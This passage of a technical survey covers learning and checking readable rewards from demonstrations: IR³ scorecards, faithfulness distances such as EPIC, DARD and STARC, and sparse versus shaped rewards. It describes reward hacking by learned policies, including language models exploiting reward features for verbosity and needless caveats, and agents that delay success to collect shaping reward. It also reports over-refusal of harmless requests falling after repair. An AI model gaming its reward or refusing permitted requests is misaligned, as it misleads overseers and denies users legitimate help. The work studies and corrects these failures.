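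Rounding also does not explain why an answer belongs to, for example, the second of three groups. The groups depend on the other answers in the batch, so the same answer can get a different reward in another batch.

### Splitting a reconstructed reward into features

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a language model before and after training on a hidden reward model, and infer a reward that accounts for the change. They use the trained model's answers as the demonstrations.

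They assume that training multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(R), where R is the unknown reward. To estimate R, they show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, all to the same prompt. The network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. Its probability of picking answer i is

exp(R(i)) / Σⱼ exp(R(j)).

An ideal R is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer became, up to a constant for each prompt. It resembles a discriminator's output, but it does not flatten during training because both language models stay fixed. R does not reward qualities that both models share, such as grammar if both always write grammatical sentences.

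The second stage makes R readable. The network's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, learns to rebuild that list as a sum of a few features drawn from a much larger dictionary. The reward then becomes approximately a sum as well:

R ≈ constant + Σ weight × activation, with only a few active features per answer.

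If a feature for unnecessary caveats has a weight of 0.4 and an activation of 3, it adds 1.2 to the answer's reward. Beigi and colleagues call this breakdown of the reward by feature a scorecard. To name a feature they want to inspect, they have GPT-4o summarise the passages that activate it most.

In the third stage, Beigi and colleagues look for features that reward bad habits. They collect 100 to 500 answers that exploit the hidden reward model, for example by being needlessly long. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward on these answers and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For long answers they found 22 such features, covering verbosity, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. But someone has to recognise a bad habit before they can collect examples of it.

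The reconstructed reward was fairly accurate: when Beigi and colleagues tested it against five known reward models, the rank correlation between true and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained the original language model on the reconstructed reward. On average, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model being imitated 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Plain imitation reached 38.5%. This training used the full network rather than the scorecard, so the win rates don't measure how much the simplification loses.

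The repairs do use the scorecard. One method removes the flagged features from the reward and trains the language model further on the rest, and another subtracts their contributions as a penalty. The share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 23.4% to 10.8% with removal and 8.2% with the penalty, compared with 14.5% for the best existing method tested. The model still refused about 91% of harmful requests.

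### Which reward the agent trains on

| Method | What people read | What the agent trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | A simpler equivalent reward | The original network |
| Distillation | A tree or other simple model | Usually the original network |
| Rounding | Nothing new | The rounded scores |
| IR³, as an audit | The scorecard | The hidden reward model |
| IR³, as a repair | The scorecard | An edited scorecard |
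| GRACE | A program | The same program |

GRACE, by Sapora and colleagues, uses a language model to search for a reward function written as code, so a wrong line is a fault in the reward itself, and correcting the line corrects the reward. A fault in a distilled tree may come from the original network or from fitting the tree to it, and editing the tree has no effect on an agent that trains on the network.

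The repaired version of IR³ only partly closes this gap. The agent trains on the features that people read about, but a neural network still computes their activations, and their names are summaries written by another language model. An agent might learn to activate a feature called "helpful detail" with text that is neither helpful nor detailed.

Preprocessing has the smallest gap because the network and its simplified version have the same optimal policies. But real training rarely finds an optimal policy, and Jenner and Gleave note that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an agent trained on the network may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

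Learning a reward in a readable form from the start need not reduce performance much. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that reward trees can be competitive with neural rewards on three simulated jet-handling tasks. However, those trees were learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations.

Explaining a reward after training is the only option if the network is already in use, or if its inputs have no named features. It also allows several kinds of explanation for the same network. For example, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert use pairs of contrasting trajectories in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*.

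A developer can combine the two routes by distilling the network into a tree and training a new agent on the tree. People and the agent then use the same reward, and the fit error matters only through its effect on the new agent's behaviour, which the developer can measure. This requires a second training run and loses whatever the tree failed to capture.

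## Testing whether a readable reward is faithful to the expert

A readable reward is faithful to the extent that it matches what the expert was pursuing, including in situations that no demonstration covers. A reader can check every line of a short reward and find nothing wrong, yet still not know whether it is faithful. Tests of faithfulness range from sorting recorded states to retraining agents in altered environments. Most work only in benchmarks, where the expert is a trained agent and the experimenter knows the reward it was trained on.

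### Sorting expert states from other states

The easiest test to run checks whether the reward scores held-out expert states above states from other sources. It requires neither the true reward nor a training run. Sapora and colleagues used it on GRACE's programs, which reached an accuracy of 1.0.

A learned reward can score perfectly on this test and still favor the wrong behavior, because the test evaluates one state at a time. In the four-cell corridor, suppose the reward is 1 for entering the dock, 0.9 for entering cell 3 and 0 for everything else. Its accuracy is perfect because it scores the success state above all others. But with γ = 0.9, a robot in cell 3 gets a return of 1 if it docks and 4.26 if it shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever.

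The result also depends on where the other states come from. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on data similar to the test set. An agent that optimises the reward soon moves outside that data, towards whatever the reward overvalues.

### Training an agent on the reward

The usual test trains an agent on the learned reward and scores the agent with the true one. The simplest summary is the share of expert return kept:

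share = learner's return / expert's return.

This ratio breaks down when returns are negative. In a pendulum task that Fu and colleagues used, the expert scored −179.6 and AIRL's policy −204.7. The share is 1.14, although AIRL did worse. A correction measures both scores from that of a policy that acts at random:

corrected share = (learner − random) / (expert − random).

The random policy scored −654.5 on the pendulum, so the corrected share is 0.95. The correction matters less when random behaviour scores close to zero. On the simulated ant, the expert scored 1,537.9, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 1,089.3 and the random policy scored −108.1, so the share is 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 with it.

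Either share can be misleadingly low or high. For example, it is low if the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. Training a second agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, shows how much of the loss comes from the algorithm.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an example in which the agent's score overstates how faithful the learned reward is. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so its score is perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

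The result of a test also depends on which agent is scored. Adversarial methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy may do well even if the reward is useless for training another agent. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze task where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps the original policy took but not for the different steps an untrained agent tries. Anyone who wants to keep the reward rather than the policy should therefore check the score of a newly trained agent.

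### Comparing the states that expert and learner visit

Two agents can earn the same return in different ways, so a more detailed test compares how often each visits every state. If their discounted visits match exactly, their returns also match under any true reward that depends only on the state.

Baimukashev and colleagues made this comparison for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, using 40 trajectories each from the expert and the learner. They measured the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. In the corridor, a robot that walks straight to the dock spends a third of its steps in each of cells 1, 2 and 3. One that turns back once from cell 2 spends 40% in cell 1, 40% in cell 2 and 20% in cell 3. Moving a fifteenth of the probability from cell 1 to cell 2 and two fifteenths from cell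 2 to cell 3 turns the second distribution into the first, so the distance is 0.2 cells. On Walker2d, the policy trained on the 16-term formula was closer to the expert than policies trained on hand-picked, random or plain linear features.

This test needs no true reward, so it also works with human demonstrations. But it evaluates the policy and gives little information about the reward. SQIL, for example, could score very well without learning a reward, because it trains the policy to reach demonstrated states. The test also penalises a learner for taking a different route that the expert would have considered just as good. If a reward captures the goal but not the expert's habits, a moderate distance may even be the right result.

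### Correlation with the true reward

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. For HalfCheetah, Baimukashev and colleagues calculated the total reward of each of 150 runs under both the true reward and their 12-term formula, and the two totals had a correlation of 0.78. The method learned from states alone, without rewards, so this correlation is evidence that the formula captures part of what the expert was trained to do.

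However, all 150 runs came from the expert's data, and the method also learned from 150 expert runs, apparently the same ones. The expert's returns on this task varied little, with a standard deviation below 2% of the mean. The correlation therefore shows how well the formula distinguishes excellent runs from slightly better ones, not how it scores a fall, a backward somersault or any other behaviour that a learner might discover. It also doesn't show whether the formula rewards the right steps within a run, because errors on single steps can cancel in the total.

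Gleave and colleagues built a reward to expose this weakness. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true one everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the maze, where it pays more than the goal does. The expert almost never goes there. The correlations below, converted from the distances they report, are between total rewards on expert runs:

| Reward | Correlation with true reward on expert runs | Return of a new agent trained on it |
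|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.98 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.74 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.45 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −0.04 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 1.00 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a higher correlation trained better agents. The reward learned from comparisons had a slightly lower correlation than the HalfCheetah formula but trained agents nearly as well as the true reward did. However, agents trained on Mirage failed even though it had a perfect correlation. Adding random behaviour to the test runs lowered its correlation only to 0.94.

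Correlating total rewards can also mislead when runs start in different places, because potential shaping changes each run's return by an amount that depends on its starting state. With potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0 in the four cells, the direct routes from cells 1, 2 and 3 have returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under the original corridor reward, and −0.19, −1.1 and −2 under the shaped one. The correlation is almost exactly −1, although both rewards have the same best policy.

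### Removing the shaping first

Comparing rewards step by step keeps errors from cancelling, but shaping also distorts this comparison. Over the corridor's six steps, the original reward and its shaped version have a correlation of −0.66. Anyone relying on this figure would reject a reward that is equivalent to the true one.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance designed to ignore such differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts with *canonicalisation*, which replaces each reward with a standard version shared by every reward that differs from it only by shaping:

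C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every step that leaves s, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. The average for leaving s′ likewise cancels γΦ(s′), and the last term removes a constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change it.

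EPIC comes with a limit on *regret*, the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K measures how badly the chosen steps cover what the two best policies do. The limit holds even if the environment's dynamics change, provided the chosen steps still cover those policies. It is very loose, though. In the corridor, with all six steps equally likely, K is at least 6 and the limit is at least 390 times the distance. Only a distance below about 0.002 would rule out losing the entire return of 0.81.

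Another difficulty is that EPIC needs rewards for steps that cannot happen, such as one from cell 1 straight into the dock, because it draws S and S′ independently. A formula over states will return some number for such a step, but a learned network was not trained on any like it, so its output is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. They found that these arbitrary values can make EPIC useless for comparing learned rewards.

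Their own distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are actually possible:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

with S′ a possible successor of s, and S″ of s′. Shaping still cancels exactly. The last term can pair an S′ with an S″ that does not follow from it, but such steps are much closer to real ones than a jump across the room. In two simulated physical tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents much better than EPIC did. Wulfe and colleagues prove no limit on regret, however, and Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can still give a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible steps.

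### Measuring against a fixed policy

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The simplest version picks any fixed policy π, works out its expected return V(s) from each state, and uses it to remove the shaping:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The policy that always goes right has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1, 2 and 3 under the original corridor reward, and −0.19, −1.1 and −2 under the shaped reward. For the step left from cell 2, the original reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The shaped reward for that step is −1.1, which gives −1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.19) − (−1.1) = −0.171 as well. The two rewards also agree on the other five steps. Both become 0 for every step right, and −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19 for the steps left from cells 1, 2 and 3. The numbers for the steps left are easy to interpret, since each shows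 how much return a robot loses by stepping left once and then going right all the way.

The next step divides each canonical reward by its size, so that scale does not matter, and the last measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. They also prove limits in both directions. Suppose training moves an agent from one policy to another that the learned reward scores at least as highly. The true return it loses is then at most

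U × (highest possible true return − lowest possible true return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the given environment. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

| Distance | What it needs besides the two rewards | What its inventors prove about regret |
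|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for impossible steps too | An upper limit for the two best policies, under any dynamics the chosen steps cover |
| DARD | A model of the environment | Nothing |
| STARC | The values of a fixed policy | Upper and lower limits for all pairs of policies, in one environment |

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, where they could calculate regret exactly. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. These correlations depended heavily on how the distances were calculated. Measuring size and distance with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one choice of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

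The estimates were much less accurate in a continuous environment, where Skalse and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negated true reward, whose correct value is 2. The order is right, so the test can rank several candidate rewards, but a developer with a single candidate and a distance of 0.9 could not tell whether the reward was perfect or badly wrong.

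### Which steps the comparison covers

A distance measure cannot detect a fault in a part of the environment that the test steps never reach. The Mirage reward had an EPIC distance from the true reward of 0.00005 on expert steps and 0.017 on random steps, lower than any learned reward's. Only a mixture of expert and random behaviour exposed the fault, with a distance of 0.397, because expert behaviour often got the point round the wall and random behaviour then took it away from the goal.

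The recorded steps may also be too few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. EPIC then averages over different next states for different starting states, so the shaping no longer cancels. In the corridor, for example, the average potential of the next cell is 1.5 from cell 1, 2 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3.

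Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to the canonicalisation so it can use whatever steps were recorded. It avoids STARC's value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent. They tested it in settings from gridworlds to StarCraft II and hospital records. Rewards inferred from the same agent came out closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than under earlier distances. This shows that it can be used to tell agents apart, which is weaker than showing that it predicts how much return an agent will lose.

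A developer can also use a distance to compare two learned rewards when the true one is unknown. For instance, when a network is distilled into a tree, a distance that ignores shaping measures the fit better than the average squared difference does. Gleave and colleagues also suggest learning rewards with several methods and trusting the largest group that agree. They note that the limit on regret would let findings about one reward carry over to others close to it, so a person could read the simplest reward in the group. But methods that learn from the same demonstrations can make the same mistake, such as rewarding the dashboard light.

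### Retraining in a changed environment

Two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and disagree in another. In the corridor, the STARC distance between the docking reward and the step penalty is 0. When a stairwell replaces the wall beside cell 1, the distance rises to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, because only the step penalty favours falling down the stairwell.

An experimenter who does not know in advance which rewards will diverge can change the environment, train a new agent on the learned reward and score it with the true one. Fu and colleagues did this with the ant that lost the use of two legs. Agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, or 41% of the 315.5 scored by agents trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had trained on the undamaged ant scored −58.8. The learned reward clearly captured some of the goal, but the agents trained on it missed most of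 the achievable return.

Moving the wall in a maze gave less consistent results. Fu and colleagues reported that new agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reliably reached the goal. When Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL on the same kind of maze and moved the wall, new agents trained on the learned reward scored −22.7, while those trained on the true reward scored −6.6. Agents trained on the learned reward had also failed in the original maze, so the moved wall alone does not explain the failure. The two results suggest that one successful transfer is weak evidence about a method.

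The scores are also noisy. In the altered maze, agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.0 over nine runs and beat agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward cannot be more faithful than the true one, so the difference must come from chance in training or from the learned reward being easier to optimise. Differences of this size between two learned rewards are therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

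Retraining only tests the changes that somebody thought of, and it is easier to think of useful changes by reading a rule than by inspecting a network. The automaton that Topper and colleagues inferred for the recharging robot rewards recharging while wet, so an experimenter can start the robot in the water and see what it does. The HalfCheetah formula contains the term 1.03s₁₀²s₅, which is a reason to start that robot in states where s₁₀ is extreme.

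### Testing whether people understand the reward

A neural network could score perfectly on all of these tests. None of them measures whether a person reading the reward can predict what it will favour or notice what is wrong with it.

According to Wehner and colleagues, Sanneman and Shah tested several simple explanations of linear rewards in 2021 and 2022, measuring how effective each was and how much mental work it required. Their results would not carry over directly to a tree or an automaton, where the effect of one feature depends on others.

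Wehner and colleagues' method explains a neural reward with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state. One trajectory shows what the agent did, the other shows an alternative, and each comes with its average reward. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer could guess that the reward penalises swerving. The method searches for alternatives using six criteria, including how much the two rewards differ, how similar the trajectories are and how short they are.

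The test used a small grid that represents a burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and fight a fire. AIRL learned a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories, and the search produced 800 pairs to explain it. The "reader" was a second neural network. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from the pairs to predict the reward of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they explained at most about a third of the variation. Randomly chosen pairs led to much worse predictions.

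Wehner and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the modest result, including too few pairs and a learned reward that often scored similar situations differently. They also say that the experiment does not show whether the explanations help people, and they call for a study with human participants. Pairs chosen for their brevity, for example, were no more useful to the network, but people might benefit from them much more because they can follow only a few features at once, while a network can weigh dozens.

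The most direct test of a readable reward would be to plant an error and ask people to find it. An experimenter could learn a decision tree from demonstrations, reverse one of its conditions, and show participants either the altered tree or the original. Other participants would see saliency maps of a neural reward with the same fault. The experimenter would record how many people find the error, how many report errors in the unaltered tree, and how long they take. Reporting false alarms is essential because a participant who objects to every rule will find every planted error. Wehner and colleagues' experiment is not a substitute for this test because its reward was a network and it had no human participants.

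### When the expert is a person

Calculating a share of expert return, a correlation with the true reward or a distance from it requires a recorded true reward, which a driver or a doctor can't provide. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators could train a substitute on a large set of human data and compare other learned rewards with it. But the substitute is also learned, so it can be wrong in the same ways.

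Experiments with simulated experts do not fill this gap. Baimukashev and colleagues, for example, used agents trained on a fixed reward as their experts, and they list the lack of human demonstrations as a limitation. A person may not follow any fixed reward. Someone who takes the longer road home may like the view, believe the road is faster, or not have thought about the choice. The reward should include a term for the view only in the first case, but the recorded route is the same in all three. More recordings in the same city may never distinguish these cases.

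A developer can still test the candidate rewards by recording the person in a new situation where the candidates predict different behaviour. For example, the developer could close the viewpoint on the longer road or tell the driver which road is faster. Each test can eliminate candidates, and a readable reward makes the next test easier to design. The remaining candidates have predicted the person's behaviour so far, but they may not reflect the person's reasons. Asking the person to read the reward provides a different kind of evidence, but people can be wrong about why they act, and they may approve a rule just because it sounds sensible.

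## How sparse rewards slow training, and what restores the speed

Even when a reward matches the expert's goal exactly, an agent may not find the best policy in a reasonable time, because it learns only from the rewards it receives.

The second question is hard in this way only when rewards are sparse over states. The negative of the distance to the dock is a very short formula, but it gives a robot feedback after every step on whether it has moved closer. The 12-term HalfCheetah formula also rewards or penalizes the agent at almost every step. A program that rewards only success gives no feedback until the agent succeeds.

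### The wait for the first reward

In a simple example, an agent starts at the left end of a row of cells, next to a wall, and the goal is n cells to the right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Before training, it moves left or right with equal probability, and it stays in place if it tries to move into the wall.

The agent needs 2 steps on average to get from the first cell to the second. It needs 4 to get from the second to the third, because half of its moves take it back and it then has to make up the lost ground. Each further cell takes 2 steps more than the one before, so the average total is

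2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1).

That is 12 steps for n = 3 and 9,900 for n = 99, where a direct walk would take 99. Every reward is 0 until the agent first arrives, so before then it cannot learn from rewards that moving right is better than moving left.

Reaching the goal for the first time doesn't help much either. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and updates it using the estimates for the next state. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step, so the agent starts the next episode with no more guidance than before.

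The wait is far longer if every left move sends the agent back to the start. The agent then needs n consecutive right moves, and getting them takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. For n = 20, that is about 2.1 million steps, compared with 420 in the ordinary row.

The demonstrations used to learn a reward can also help the agent reach that reward sooner, if it starts from a policy cloned from them. If the clone moves right 90% of the time, it reaches a goal 99 cells away in about 124 steps. This works only where the clone is reasonably good, so it may not help in a changed environment.

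Another option is potential shaping with a potential of 1 in every cell except the goal. With γ = 0.9, each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1 and the step into the goal gives 0. If the Q-learning estimates start at 0, the agent lowers its estimate of every action it tries and comes to prefer actions it has tried less. It therefore explores more systematically, even though the potential contains no information about where the goal is.

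### Rewarding a few extra states

Potentials that contain such information help much more. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) discusses the extreme case, in which each state's potential is the best return available from it. In the four-cell corridor, the reward is then 0 for every step right and minus the return lost for every step left, so an agent that looks only at its immediate reward acts perfectly. But such a reward is nonzero in most states, and Devidze and colleagues want one that is easier to interpret.

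Their method, EXPRD, designs a new reward that an agent can learn from more quickly. It starts with a model of the environment, the best policies and a known reward given only at the goal, rather than with demonstrations. The user sets a limit B on the number of non-goal states in which the new reward may be nonzero.

Within that limit, the method maximises *informativeness*, which measures how soon the consequences of a wrong action show up in the rewards. Let δ(s, a) be the return an agent loses under the original reward by taking the wrong action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let δₕ(s, a) be the corresponding loss under the new reward, counting only the current step and the next h. Then

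informativeness = −Σ max(0, δ(s, a) − δₕ(s, a)),

summed over all states, all wrong actions and several values of h. The highest possible value is 0, which means that every mistake shows its full cost within each of these horizons.

In the corridor, stepping left from cells 1, 2 and 3 lowers the return by 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19. If only the immediate reward counts (h = 0), only the mistake in cell 3 is detectable from the original reward, because the alternative there is to dock for a reward of 1. The original reward's informativeness is therefore −(0.081 + 0.171) = −0.252. Counting one more step (h = 1) raises this to −0.081, and counting two more (h = 2) raises it to 0.

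When at most one extra state is allowed and h = 0, the best choice is cell 2. For example, a reward of −0.171 for stepping left there raises informativeness from −0.252 to −0.081. Using cell 1 would raise it only to −0.171.

Extra rewards can easily change what the agent should do. If a robot in cell 2 gets +1 for going right and −1 for going left, its return is 1.9 if it docks and 5.26 if it shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever. EXPRD therefore requires any policy that is optimal under the new reward to be optimal under the original as well. Potential shaping guarantees more, because it also keeps every originally optimal policy optimal. EXPRD may make some of those policies suboptimal, which gives it more freedom to leave states without a reward.

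Checking every possible set of B states would take too long, so the algorithm adds one state at a time. At each step, it calculates the best reward that satisfies the constraint with each remaining state added, then keeps the state that helps most. With a limit of 5 states on a grid of 49 cells with one goal, the algorithm solves 230 optimisation problems, each with up to 196 unknown rewards.

Devidze and colleagues tested the method on such a grid, divided into four rooms, with a single rewarded action in one corner. They trained Q-learning agents on several rewards and scored them with the original one:

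| Reward | Non-goal cells with a reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, +1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones | 5, chosen by hand-made scores | Agents learned suboptimal behaviour |
| EXPRD, using the same cells | 5 | The suboptimal behaviour disappeared |
| EXPRD, choosing its own cells | 3 | About as good as EXPRD with the hand-picked cells |
| EXPRD, choosing its own cells | 5 | Fast learning with a still sparse reward |
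| Shaping with the best returns | Most cells | Learning became trivial |

The values mattered more than the choice of cells, since one set of values for the same five cells misled agents and another set helped them. Three well-chosen cells out of 48 were enough to be useful.

In the second, harder test, an agent on a line had to pick up a key near one end and take it to a goal at the other. Agents could not learn this from the original reward. They learned it with EXPRD, whether or not it was limited to five extra states, and with full shaping. The five-state version gave a high reward for picking up the key, so the algorithm found the subgoal a person would have named.

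EXPRD requires the best policy before it can design a reward, and someone who has that policy can usually just use it. The method makes more sense when the learner is a person, as in an educational game, or when a simplified version of the task is easy to solve. In the line task, Devidze and colleagues divided the continuous positions into 20 segments, solved that smaller problem, and gave every position in a segment the same reward. EXPRD could also start from a sparse reward inferred from demonstrations, if the environment has a model small enough to solve.

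In a later version, described in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a teacher watches the learner's policy and keeps revising the reward to suit what the learner can already do. In the key task, the reward also has to fit a small tree of questions, such as whether the agent has the key. Each revision may be readable, but a person who wants to know what the agent trained on has to read them all. Devidze also proposes a method without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own extra rewards and gets bonuses for exploring.

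### Shaping terms inside a program

The same problem arose in GRACE, the search in which a language model writes reward programs. In its OpenTwoDoors task, an agent must open two doors in a given order. Sapora and colleagues report that a correct but unshaped program left the agent stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

They fixed this by changing the instructions to the language model. Besides the states that the program misjudged, the model now received complete expert trajectories, with the reward the program currently gave each state. It had to rewrite the program so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's path. Agents trained on the new program learned much faster and ended up performing much better.

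Sparsity may not fully explain why the first, unshaped program failed. On the same task, agents trained on the environment's own reward, which is also sparse, succeeded every time after 10 million steps. The program may have had another fault, such as a partial reward that the agent learned to collect without going further.

Shaping terms of this kind can also change the goal, because they need not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). One published BabyAI program gives a reward of 100 when the agent faces the target object, which ends the episode in a task such as "go to the red ball". Until then, it gives a reward of 1/(1 + d) per step, where d is the distance to the object.

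An agent that stands beside the ball without facing it therefore gets 0.5 per step. With the published discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 100 steps, turning to the ball at once gives a return of 100, while waiting 99 steps and turning on the last gives about 138. The program's author meant the distance term as a hint, but the best policy under this reward is to delay success. The success rate would not reveal the problem, since the agent that waits also succeeds.

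The shaping terms also make the program harder to read. In the sparse version, a reader only has to check what counts as success, but shaping means they also have to work out whether the agent can get more reward by delaying success to collect partial rewards. That depends on the discount factor and the episode length, which don't appear in the program.

### Keeping the guidance separate

Another approach is to leave the sparse reward r as it is and train the agent on

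r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

People read r, and only the training algorithm uses Φ. The potential Φ can be a large neural network, because no choice of Φ changes which policies are best. A poor choice can still slow training. For example, with potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0 in the corridor, the robot's first visit to the dock earns −2, the lowest reward available, so the robot needs more experience to learn that docking is worthwhile.

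In this form, the distance hint still gives the agent feedback on its way to the ball, but the agent gains nothing by delaying. With Φ = 1/(1 + d), moving from two cells away to one cell away adds about 0.17 to the reward, while each step of waiting beside the ball subtracts 0.0005.

The program has to recalculate the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches. Fu and colleagues warn that shaped rewards may stop producing optimal behaviour when the environment changes, and this happens when the old shaping values are stored as part of the reward. This is why the step penalty, which is the docking reward shaped by a potential of 1 in cells 1 to 3, sent the corridor robot down the stairwell. If the potential is kept separate from the reward, falling ends the episode in a state with a potential of 0, so the robot receives 0 − 1 = −1 for the fall and walks to the dock instead.

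AIRL learns its reward g and its shaping potential h as separate functions, so its structure is already suitable. Chang and colleagues used readable curves for both in their intensive care study, but only g needs to be readable. A method could use a small tree for g and a neural network for h. Penalizing nonzero values of g would then tend to move the dense part of the function into h.

Like preprocessing, shaping preserves only the best policies, so a person who has read r still needs to check what the trained agent does.

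### One score per answer or one per word

*Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares sparse and dense rewards learned from the same demonstrations. The demonstrations are worked solutions to exam-style questions, and the learner is a language model. Every reward is a neural network, so the comparison shows the effect of how often the reward is given, separately from the effect of interpretability.

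The network is a discriminator that can score every token (a word or part of a word). Fanconi and colleagues used it in three ways. The *sparse* version scores an answer once, at the end. The *interval* version scores it every few tokens, and the *dense* version scores every token. In the sparse and interval versions, each token receives the next available score.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that each trained model answered correctly on a single attempt. "Imitation" means training the model directly on the expert solutions:

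| Questions | Language model | Imitation | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
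| MedReason (medicine) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

The sparse reward was the best of the three in six of the nine cases. In mathematics, it averaged 85.6%, against 64.2% for the dense reward. In medicine, both averaged 71.2%, and the differences there were within the margin of error of about two points.

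Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's poor results to instability. A discriminator that judges every token makes many small mistakes, and the language model learns from all of them. A single score per answer is less sensitive to these mistakes, but training can still collapse with a sparse reward. In an earlier round of experiments, it collapsed in three of 32 runs, two with dense rewards and one with a sparse reward. The sparse run ended with 0% accuracy.

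These results do not contradict the calculation for the row of cells. "Sparse" here means one score per answer, and even wrong answers get one. The language model can therefore compare several attempts at the same question from the start of training, whereas the agent in the row gets only zeros until it reaches the goal. The study also compares accuracy after the same number of training steps, not learning speed.

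The way Fanconi and colleagues label the examples may also favour the sparse reward. The discriminator treats the learner's own answers as good if they reach the same final answer as the expert, and as bad otherwise. This label describes the whole answer, so it suits a single score at the end better than a score for each word. In a test with a smaller model and interval rewards, checking the final answer this way raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

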